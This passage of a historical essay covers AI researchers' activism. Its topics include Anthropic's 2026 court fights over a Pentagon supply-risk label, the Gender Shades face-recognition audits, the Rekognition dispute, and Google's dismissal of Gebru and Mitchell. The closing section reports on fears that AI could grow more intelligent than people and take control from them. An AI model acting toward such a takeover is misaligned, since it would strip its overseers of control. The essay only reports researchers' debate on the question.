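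The market had also changed. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's blacklisting had shown that a company could be punished for refusing. Engineers could decline to build Maven because it was separate software, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the people who improve it for ordinary customers also improve it for the Pentagon. An anonymous DeepMind researcher described this problem to Fortune, but noted that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher was more worried about the precedent for later models.

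### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. The cases went to different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocks the designation and the ban on federal use |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
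| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Finds unlawful retaliation and permanently blocks the first designation |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had abandoned most of its original case. It no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic had lost officials' trust by making hostile statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its criticism. As evidence, she cited Hegseth's proposal to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and the Pentagon's continued negotiations with the company afterwards.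 She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk notes.

The Washington court was more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his statutory or constitutional powers, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable. But the models the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's rivals are just as unpredictable.

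Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the Pentagon, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of products that contractors supply to the armed forces. It does not explain why Hegseth also barred contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

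Lin's ruling provides evidence of retaliation beyond timing, although the appeals court rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims about the second designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree, but based this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

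Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts, and other companies accepted the terms it had refused. But the refusal attracted some support in Congress. By late July, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill contained wording that would stop the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This wording would protect companies that refuse in future, but it would not restrict what the Pentagon does with AI.

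### The treaty that the 2015 signers wanted

A treaty could restrict every country's use of autonomous weapons, whichever company supplied them. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons pledged to develop new rules within two years, but they did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 members have to agree, so a few can block the rest. A campaigner whom Conn quotes complained of the same obstacle in 2017.

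Little of this outcome can be traced to AI researchers. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a year before the 2015 letter. Walsh said the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015). He also hoped the KAIST boycott, which began days before another round of talks, would make those talks more urgent. The letter gave campaigners famous names and a clear argument about an arms race, but no government is known to have changed its position because of the letter or the boycott. By 2026 the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross were calling for binding rules, and the researchers' support was a small part of a much larger campaign. Some observers and former military officials now want countries to prepare for negotiations outside the UN framework, where no single state could veto a treaty, though the biggest arms producers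 could decline to sign it.

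## Objections to face recognition research, 2018–2021

Face recognition was already on sale, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons were mostly arguing about machines that nobody had deployed. Researchers could therefore buy access to the software, test it on photographs and count its mistakes. Companies corrected many of those mistakes within months. They took longer to decide whether the police should have the software, and the largest companies acted only in June 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd.

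### The Gender Shades audit

As a graduate student at MIT's Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini built an art installation that used a commercial program to track viewers' heads. The program worked so unreliably on darker-skinned people that a lighter-skinned colleague had to demonstrate the installation, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is black, then submitted photographs of herself to several such programs. Some detected no face, and the rest classified her as male.

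She and Timnit Gebru set out to measure the problem. Gebru did her part as a graduate student at Stanford, but by the time the paper came out she worked at Microsoft Research, so she was criticising one of her employer's products. (Google, her next employer, pushed her out in 2020 over a different paper.)

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in two standard collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on dark-skinned women and still score well overall. They made a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3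 per cent of the set.

"Gender Shades" (2018) reported tests, run in April and May 2017, of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label faces as male or female. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for at least 61 per cent of each program's mistakes. For women with the darkest skin, two of the programs did little better than chance, with error rates of more than 46 per cent.

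Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained this, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. They looked at just the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The pattern was the same, and in this group Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

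### What the companies fixed

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without saying which company was which, and published the names in February 2018. That August, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto ran the test again and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported large improvements at the original three companies. The table gives the share of people whose sex each program misidentified.

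| Program | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft said it had collected new training photographs with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and that its own fairness researchers had helped. IBM gave the audit less credit. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of its Watson AI system, said in February 2018 that the company had been working on a new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, IBM began months before it received the audit's results and would have made some of the improvement anyway.

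Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so there is no record of how fast they improved without an audit. But in 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were still close to those of the audited companies a year earlier. That similarity and the speed of the new releases make it likely that the audit led Microsoft and Face++ to improve sooner. The demand was also easy for the companies to meet, because more accurate software is a better product. All three audited companies reduced their overall error rates as well.

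A company can meet a demand for accuracy in ways that do new harm. In January 2019 IBM cited the audit when it released a collection of a million varied faces for researchers. Rivero (2020) recounts in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM’s facial recognition program* that IBM had copied the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that well-meaning auditors can hurt the people they want to protect. A program that recognises black women as reliably as white men also makes black women easier to watch. CPSR's argument that military software would not work had a similar weakness.

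### Amazon disputes the method

Amazon was selling its program, Rekognition, to police departments. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud division, called the second audit misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which predicts features such as sex or whether someone is smiling, whereas police use facial recognition, which looks for a match between two faces. He also said they had used a version that Amazon had since updated and had ignored the confidence score attached to each answer. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, he wrote, had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

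*Note to Press* (2019), by the Washington think tank ITIF, supports Wood and adds that police have no use for software that guesses a suspect's sex. That is a fair criticism of newspapers that treated the audit as a test of police searches.

The point about confidence is harder to judge because the error rate depends on which answers are counted. Suppose a program gets 17 faces in 100 wrong, but reports at least 99 per cent confidence for only 60 of the 100 and gets 2 of those wrong. Its error rate is 17 per cent across all answers and about 3 per cent across the confident ones. IBM got its figure of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women in roughly this way, by leaving out answers below 99 per cent confidence. Amazon recommended the same threshold to police, but the lower error rate applies in practice only if officers discard the answers below it.

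In the spring of 2019, AI researchers answered Wood in an open letter. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signers, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* later reported about 45. The signers included Gebru; Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, the signers argued that facial analysis and facial recognition are closely related and can share training data, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. They also warned that officers might trust a computer's answer too readily.

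The letter's signers defended the audit and also called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, because no law or standard protected people from its misuse. Academics had earlier made a similar demand in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Amazon Employees*, siding with Amazon workers, shareholders and more than 70 civil rights groups. The 2019 signers who worked for Google, Microsoft and Facebook risked little, since they were criticising another company's sales.

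The signers turned out to be right about bias in face recognition generally. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times more often for African American and Asian faces than for white ones. Rekognition, which Amazon went on selling to the police, was not among the algorithms tested. Wood had explained that nobody could download it for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

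### Joseph Redmon stops

Joseph Redmon gave up the research itself. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast and widely used program for finding objects in images. He had already made his doubts public in his paper on the third version, where he joked bitterly that the people paying for such research were Google, Facebook and the military (quoted in Clark, 2018, *ImportAI 88*). He added that researchers should consider the harm their work might do and try to reduce it, writing, "We owe the world that much" (quoted in The Decoder, *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

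In February 2020 Joseph Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped working on computer vision because its military uses and threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". Researchers were arguing about a new rule at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that told authors to add a section on the possible social consequences of their work. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had asked for an example of a paper that someone should withhold for such reasons, and Redmon replied with his own decision to stop.

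Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) collected the replies, which were civil. Grosse thought that predicting social effects was difficult and best left to specialists. Redmon called this a really bad argument because it excused researchers from thinking about their work just because doing so was hard. Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, said Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness, and others suggested that he stick to medical images. Nobody is reported to have questioned Redmon's competence or state of mind, the way Samuel had questioned Wiener's.

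Redmon's departure hardly slowed the technology. By June, three other developers had released a fourth version of YOLO (El Bruno, 2020). Zakka's objection therefore has some force, although the announcement probably drew more attention to the subject than another paper would have done. Redmon later returned to the field on roughly the terms his colleagues had suggested. According to his website, he now works at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, on models that interpret observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. In 2026 he published at a leading computer vision conference and spoke at a workshop on AI for peace. The field still avoids discussing military uses, according to *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026), which traces its military and surveillance ties through the companies that sponsor its conferences.

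### New rules for papers

The NeurIPS requirement applied to everyone who submitted a paper in 2020, including people who did pure theory. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) studied a sample of the resulting statements and found that authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed greatly in how specific they were and how sure they sounded. Such a study can't show whether anyone changed or dropped a project. The conference also began sending some papers to ethics reviewers, and rejected a handful of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

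The compulsory statement, which had prompted Redmon's announcement, lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a weaker requirement, a checklist on which authors state, among many other things, whether they have discussed harmful effects. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected all the 2020 statements, concluded that authors had needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Ethics review continued, and the 2025 checklist still included the item on harmful effects, but authors could answer that it did not apply to their work if they gave a reason.

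Researchers also tried to stop the publication of work on detecting criminal tendencies from faces. Buolamwini and Gebru had already mentioned software said to do this. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers had written such a program, that it was 80 per cent accurate and showed no racial bias, and that Springer Nature would publish the paper. The university soon took the announcement down after criticism online.

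In June a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology published a letter against the paper. More than 2,000 people eventually signed it. They argued that no program could learn criminality from faces, because the records it learns from show whom the police arrest and the courts convict. A group that the police watch more closely will look more criminal in the data, whatever its members have done. The signers asked Springer to condemn this kind of research and withdraw its offer to publish the paper, and they asked all publishers to refuse such research in future.

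Springer answered that it had never accepted the paper. An editor had decided on 16 June to reject it, about a week before the letter came out, and had told its authors on 22 June. If those dates are right, the letter cannot have caused the rejection, though the reviewers may have seen the criticism from May. Springer did not address the letter's wider demand.

### June 2020

George Floyd died under a police officer's knee in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. Within three weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on face recognition.

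IBM acted first and went furthest. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis, and condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Krishna named Floyd and other black Americans who had been killed, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. But IBM had begun to withdraw earlier. Rivero found that it had removed its face-detection tool from public sale in September 2019, after the row over the Flickr photographs, and the company told him that it had been cutting back for months. The Flickr collection was a response to the audit, so in IBM's case the decision can be traced back to the researchers. IBM also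 had less to lose than Microsoft or Amazon because it had fewer customers for the technology.

Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year halt to police use. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it wanted to give Congress time to write rules, and mentioned neither the audits nor the protests. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that the company did not explain why it was acting now. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, pointed to the two-year campaign it had led against the sales.

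The timing suggests that the protests were the main cause of Amazon's decision. Amazon had rejected the second audit for more than sixteen months and kept its police customers despite the researchers' letter, then suspended police use of Rekognition sixteen days after Floyd's death. No new study of the software had changed the technical argument in between. The audits contributed less directly, by giving campaigners and legislators well-known figures showing that the software worked worst on black women. When the protests made policing a national issue, face recognition was already a familiar complaint with a simple remedy.

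Microsoft gave up the least. It said on 11 June that it did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not start until there was a national law. It had been calling for regulation since 2018, so the protests mainly led it to state an existing position more firmly.

### What became of the promises

Microsoft's condition remains unmet. Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that members of Congress were still reviving a bill in September 2026 that would require explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems. In 2022 Microsoft had gone further than the auditors originally asked, announcing that it would retire the features that guessed a person's age, emotion and sex, the last of which *Gender Shades* had tested.

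IBM has not returned to selling general-purpose face recognition. But in 2023 journalists revealed that it had won a contract from Britain's Home Office to build a system that would let police and immigration officers match faces against a database. IBM said the system was neither general-purpose nor mass surveillance. The contract fits the wording of IBM's 2020 promise, but it would have surprised many people who read that promise at the time.

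Amazon extended its halt "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon says the halt still applies. It covers only police comparing faces in criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly, and Amazon denied that the FBI's use of Rekognition broke it. Charles Forrest, a former employee, has claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to British police despite the halt, which the company disputes (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

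A promise about police use also does not cover military use. Leaked documents indicate that in early 2024 an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for Amazon's Rekognition to analyse. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not show whether the results led to any arrest, and that Amazon said it could not see what customers did with its services. Saunders (2026) reports in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* that in November 2026, after The Guardian reported on the documents, a group of Amazon workers started a petition to end such sales to Israel.

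## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru kept her job at Microsoft after she criticised one of its products in the *Gender Shades* audit, which embarrassed the company in 2018. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that a product manager questioned her about the audit and that her laboratory promoted the press coverage on its homepage. That September she joined Google to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had formed the team in 2017. Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over a paper about large language models. These programs learn from huge collections of text to predict missing or upcoming words, and they later became the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

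The team had often succeeded with quieter objections. After one member talked to an engineer on Gmail's suggested replies, Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team helped persuade Google to offer face recognition only to vetted media companies for identifying public figures, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. Google's cloud division also adopted the team's "model cards", short public summaries of where an algorithm works well and where it fails. The face recognition decision cost Google some sales, but none of these changes threatened its main source of income.

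### What the paper argued

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models, and that nobody had invited their team. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write about the risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used earlier research, rather than new experiments, to ask whether language models were becoming too big.

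Training these models takes a lot of electricity. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one procedure, including an automatic search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

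A larger collection of text is also not necessarily more representative. OpenAI gathered the training text for its GPT-2 model by following links from the forum Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. Another collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which would also remove pages where gay and transgender people discuss their own lives. Models pick up the prejudices in their training text, and nobody can check a collection that is too large to document. Bender and colleagues therefore advised researchers to collect only as much text as they could document properly.

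The most disputed claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was that language models understand nothing. The training text contains words but not what the words refer to, so a model joins likely sequences "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability). The paper also suggested that high scores on comprehension tests might be leading researchers away from better ways to build machines that understand language.

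People nevertheless tend to assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it. Bender and colleagues warned that people would use models to write term papers, and that extremists could use them to fill message boards with imaginary supporters. Readers might also trust a mistranslation because it was fluent. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Models could also reveal personal information from their training text.

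Hubert Dreyfus had likewise argued that computer programs lacked something essential to human thought, but most of the paper's warnings do not depend on that claim. For example, a model that repeats racist insults can hurt people whether or not it understands the insults.

Several of the warnings concerned Google's business. Google had announced in 2019 that it was using its language model BERT to interpret search queries, and search brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, according to Vice. Bender and colleagues mentioned BERT more than a dozen times and warned that a biased model could distort search results. They were just as critical of OpenAI's GPT-3. Their advice to look for alternatives to ever larger models was probably the broadest threat to Google, because its researchers were working on more powerful successors to BERT.

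### From the order to the dismissals

Gebru sent the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020, and Google approved it for submission to a conference the next day. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, knew about the project and had told her he would learn from reading it. But on 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper by the 27th or remove the names of its Google authors.

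Kacholia gave a document listing the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to her but not send it. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and an assurance that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. She replied with six pages of questions and comments and asked how she could revise the paper. According to her account in MIT Technology Review, Kacholia only asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

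On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the review process more transparent in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed a mailing list for women at Google Brain. In the email, reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results, and to consider outside pressure on the company. The next day Kacholia rejected her conditions and ended her employment, saying that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

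Mitchell publicly criticised the dismissal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she then used a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google locked her out in January and dismissed her on 19 February.

### What the emails settle

| Question | Google's account | Gebru's and Mitchell's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the paper go through proper review?** | Gebru shared it one day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks | Google had approved it and often let papers through late |
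| **Was it good enough?** | It ignored research on saving energy and reducing bias | More than 30 researchers had received it for comment, and Gebru was willing to revise it |
| **How did Gebru leave?** | She resigned | Google fired her after she objected to censorship and discrimination |
| **Why did Mitchell leave?** | She took confidential documents and colleagues' private data | She was raising concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal |

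The emails largely show that Gebru did not resign, so it is more accurate to call her departure a dismissal. She had said that if Google refused her conditions, she would talk to her manager about "a last date", Alabama Public Radio reports. Google chose an earlier date without consulting her, and she first heard the news from one of her own staff.

When Dean complained about the deadline, he left out how Google usually applied it. According to an employee letter summarised by Vice, data from Google's internal reviews showed that most approvals came just before the deadline, and 41 per cent came after it. Dean acknowledged that the paper had received approval.

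He had a better point about energy. In Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he objects to citing data that were wrong by nearly a factor of 100, apparently referring to the paper. That April, he and other Google researchers published a calculation that the design search, run on Google's own hardware, would have emitted about 88 times less than the estimate Bender and colleagues had used. But researchers normally revise a paper when a figure is disputed, and Gebru had offered to do so. Conference reviewers accepted the paper nine days after her dismissal, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

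Other projects also provide evidence that Google controlled how its researchers wrote about its technology. In 2020 it introduced an additional review for "sensitive topics", which included bias in its own services. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) found at least three cases in which reviewers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, told hundreds of colleagues that lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" in a paper on extracting training text from language models, and had removed references to Google's technology and a finding that models leaked copyrighted material. Google replied that it had corrected inaccurate legal terms, which could explain some of the edits but hardly the removal of references to its own technology.

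Nobody outside Google knows who decided to stop Gebru's paper. Some employees suspected that other teams working on responsible AI thought she was intruding on their territory.

Kacholia's email is direct evidence that Google dismissed Gebru at least partly for what she wrote in an internal protest, so the case for retaliation does not rest on timing alone. Google's best answer is that a manager should not tell hundreds of people to abandon the company's diversity work. The evidence of discrimination is weaker. Other researchers told Simonite that authors could usually work through managers' objections, so Gebru's treatment was unusual. Showing that race or sex was the reason would require comparing her treatment with that of white or male researchers who resisted a similar order.

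In January, Google said that an account had sent thousands of files to several outside accounts, according to Fortune (2021). Mitchell did not deny moving files. She said she had acted to raise concerns about racial and sexual inequality and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. Google did not publish a list of the files, so outsiders cannot tell how much she took beyond her own notes.

### How colleagues and the company responded

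By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the dismissal retaliation and "unprecedented research censorship". Nearly 2,700 employees eventually signed, about two-thirds as many as had signed the letter against Project Maven. Gebru's team separately asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to apologise, reinstate her and move Kacholia to another post, but Gebru did not return.

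David Baker, an engineering director who had spent 16 years at Google, resigned in protest, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, also resigned (AI News, 2021). Bengio later left for Apple. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

Academics could put pressure on Google by refusing its money. In March 2021 a leading conference on fairness in computing, which had accepted the paper, suspended Google as a sponsor. An organiser told Times Higher Education that this was a pause while the conference reconsidered its sponsorship policy. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant. The sums were tiny for Google, but it had used sponsorship and grants to build a reputation in AI ethics. Dean admitted in May that the affair had damaged that reputation.

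Gebru also received abuse, and hostile tweets and emails were still arriving three months later, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google*. The Daily Dot reports that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called Gebru and her defenders "deranged activists" and, before the paper's release, described it as seriously flawed. Samuel had called Wiener's fears almost paranoid, but Gebru was attacked by strangers on social media as well as by colleagues.

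Google made several concessions on the day it dismissed Mitchell. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure, according to Bloomberg, and the company said it would judge executives partly on the diversity of their staff. This came close to the accountability Gebru had demanded in her email to the mailing list. Google also promised that its human resources staff would review sensitive departures, according to CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.

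The changes to research review were less favourable to critics. Gebru had wanted researchers to know who was judging their work. Dean admitted that the rules on sensitive topics were confusing, and Google made them clearer. It began testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and from product teams, whose products the researchers might criticise.

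### What became of the researchers and the paper

When the paper came out in March 2021, it listed its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to her lawyer, Google had ordered Mitchell to remove her real name. She later joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and became its chief ethics scientist.

Gebru told Simonite that researchers needed alternatives to being paid by the Defense Department or Google. On 2 December 2021, a year after her dismissal, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the MacArthur and Ford foundations and other donors. Alex Hanna, a former colleague who had accused Google of smearing both women, left the company to join her. DAIR can publish without a technology company's permission, but its researchers cannot influence Google's products from inside, as the Ethical AI team had done with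 Gmail. People in the field still listened to Gebru and Mitchell after they lost their jobs, though less respectfully than they listened to Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023 to warn about other dangers.

Researchers have cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" thousands of times, and "stochastic parrot" became a common insult for language models. The American Dialect Society chose the term as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. But in May 2021 Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant. No major company is known to have limited the size of its models because of the paper.

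### Which warnings held up

Later events have supported the paper's warnings about training text. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without describing its training text, and such secrecy became normal among the largest developers. Later that year The New York Times sued OpenAI, partly because its models could reproduce passages from the newspaper's articles. Students did start using language models to write essays. Companies have trained chatbots to avoid most open abuse, but subtler stereotypes have proved harder to remove.

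The record on energy is mixed. The estimate of 284 tonnes was a poor guide to what training a typical model emitted, and engineers have greatly reduced the energy needed for each answer. But Bender and colleagues pointed out that running a popular model might eventually use far more energy than training it. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and data centres' total energy use has kept growing.

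Two other predictions were wrong. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language, but companies now release new models several times a year. They also underestimated what larger models could do. By 2026, newer models could solve open problems in mathematics and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person days. Because these systems also learn from images, human feedback and trial and error, one can still argue that text alone cannot teach a machine what words mean. But the suspicion that larger language models were a dead end for research was badly mistaken.

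### Dismissal for content and for conduct

The warning that people would see a mind behind fluent text soon came true at Google. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudiced language, concluded that it was sentient and wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Managers reviewed his evidence and rejected the claim, as did nearly all AI researchers who commented. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned Google about this kind of mistake. Lemoine took his concerns outside the company and published his conversations with LaMDA. Google suspended him in June and dismissed him in July for breaking its rules on confidential information.

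Google gave misconduct as a reason in all three cases, but the order of events differs. Lemoine had argued his view inside Google for weeks, and the company suspended him only after he went to outsiders. That was a clear breach, and Google could have dismissed him for it even if he had been right about LaMDA. In Gebru's case, managers tried to stop the paper twelve days before she sent the email they later cited against her. Her conduct therefore cannot explain why they objected to the paper, though it may explain why they dismissed her so quickly.

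Mitchell's case is harder to classify. She appears to have broken a security rule that Google could reasonably enforce against anyone, but she was looking for evidence about how Google treated its staff. Employees often need company records to prove a complaint about mistreatment, so a rule against copying those records can give an employer grounds for dismissal even when the complaint is true.

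## How fear of losing control of AI gained standing among researchers, 2009–2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and warned that AI systems might become more intelligent than people and take control from them. Within a month, the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2009, some of the field's best-known researchers had thought such outcomes so unlikely that they wanted to reassure the public.

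### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich and Margaret Boden. The people then warning most forcefully about losing control of AI, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, were not on the list.

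Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the AAAI panel worked in three groups, on near-term problems, long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. In February 2009 the members met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. The biologists had needed to act urgently, but Horvitz and Selman (2009), in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, saw no such urgency in AI, where many researchers found progress disappointingly slow.

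The panel considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Members were sceptical of this and of any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group proposed telling outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the interim report contains no estimate of that likelihood and no supporting argument, so worried readers could rely only on the members' reputations. The panel still wanted more research on ways to check how complex systems might behave.

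In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman explained that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them alarmist. Researchers could dismiss Bostrom and Yudkowsky as outsiders, as they had Dreyfus. Selman added that many researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that, by September 2026, some of the most prominent people in AI were warning that the world was not ready for an intelligence explosion.

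### Dismissals and an insider's answer

Many researchers had not changed their minds. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

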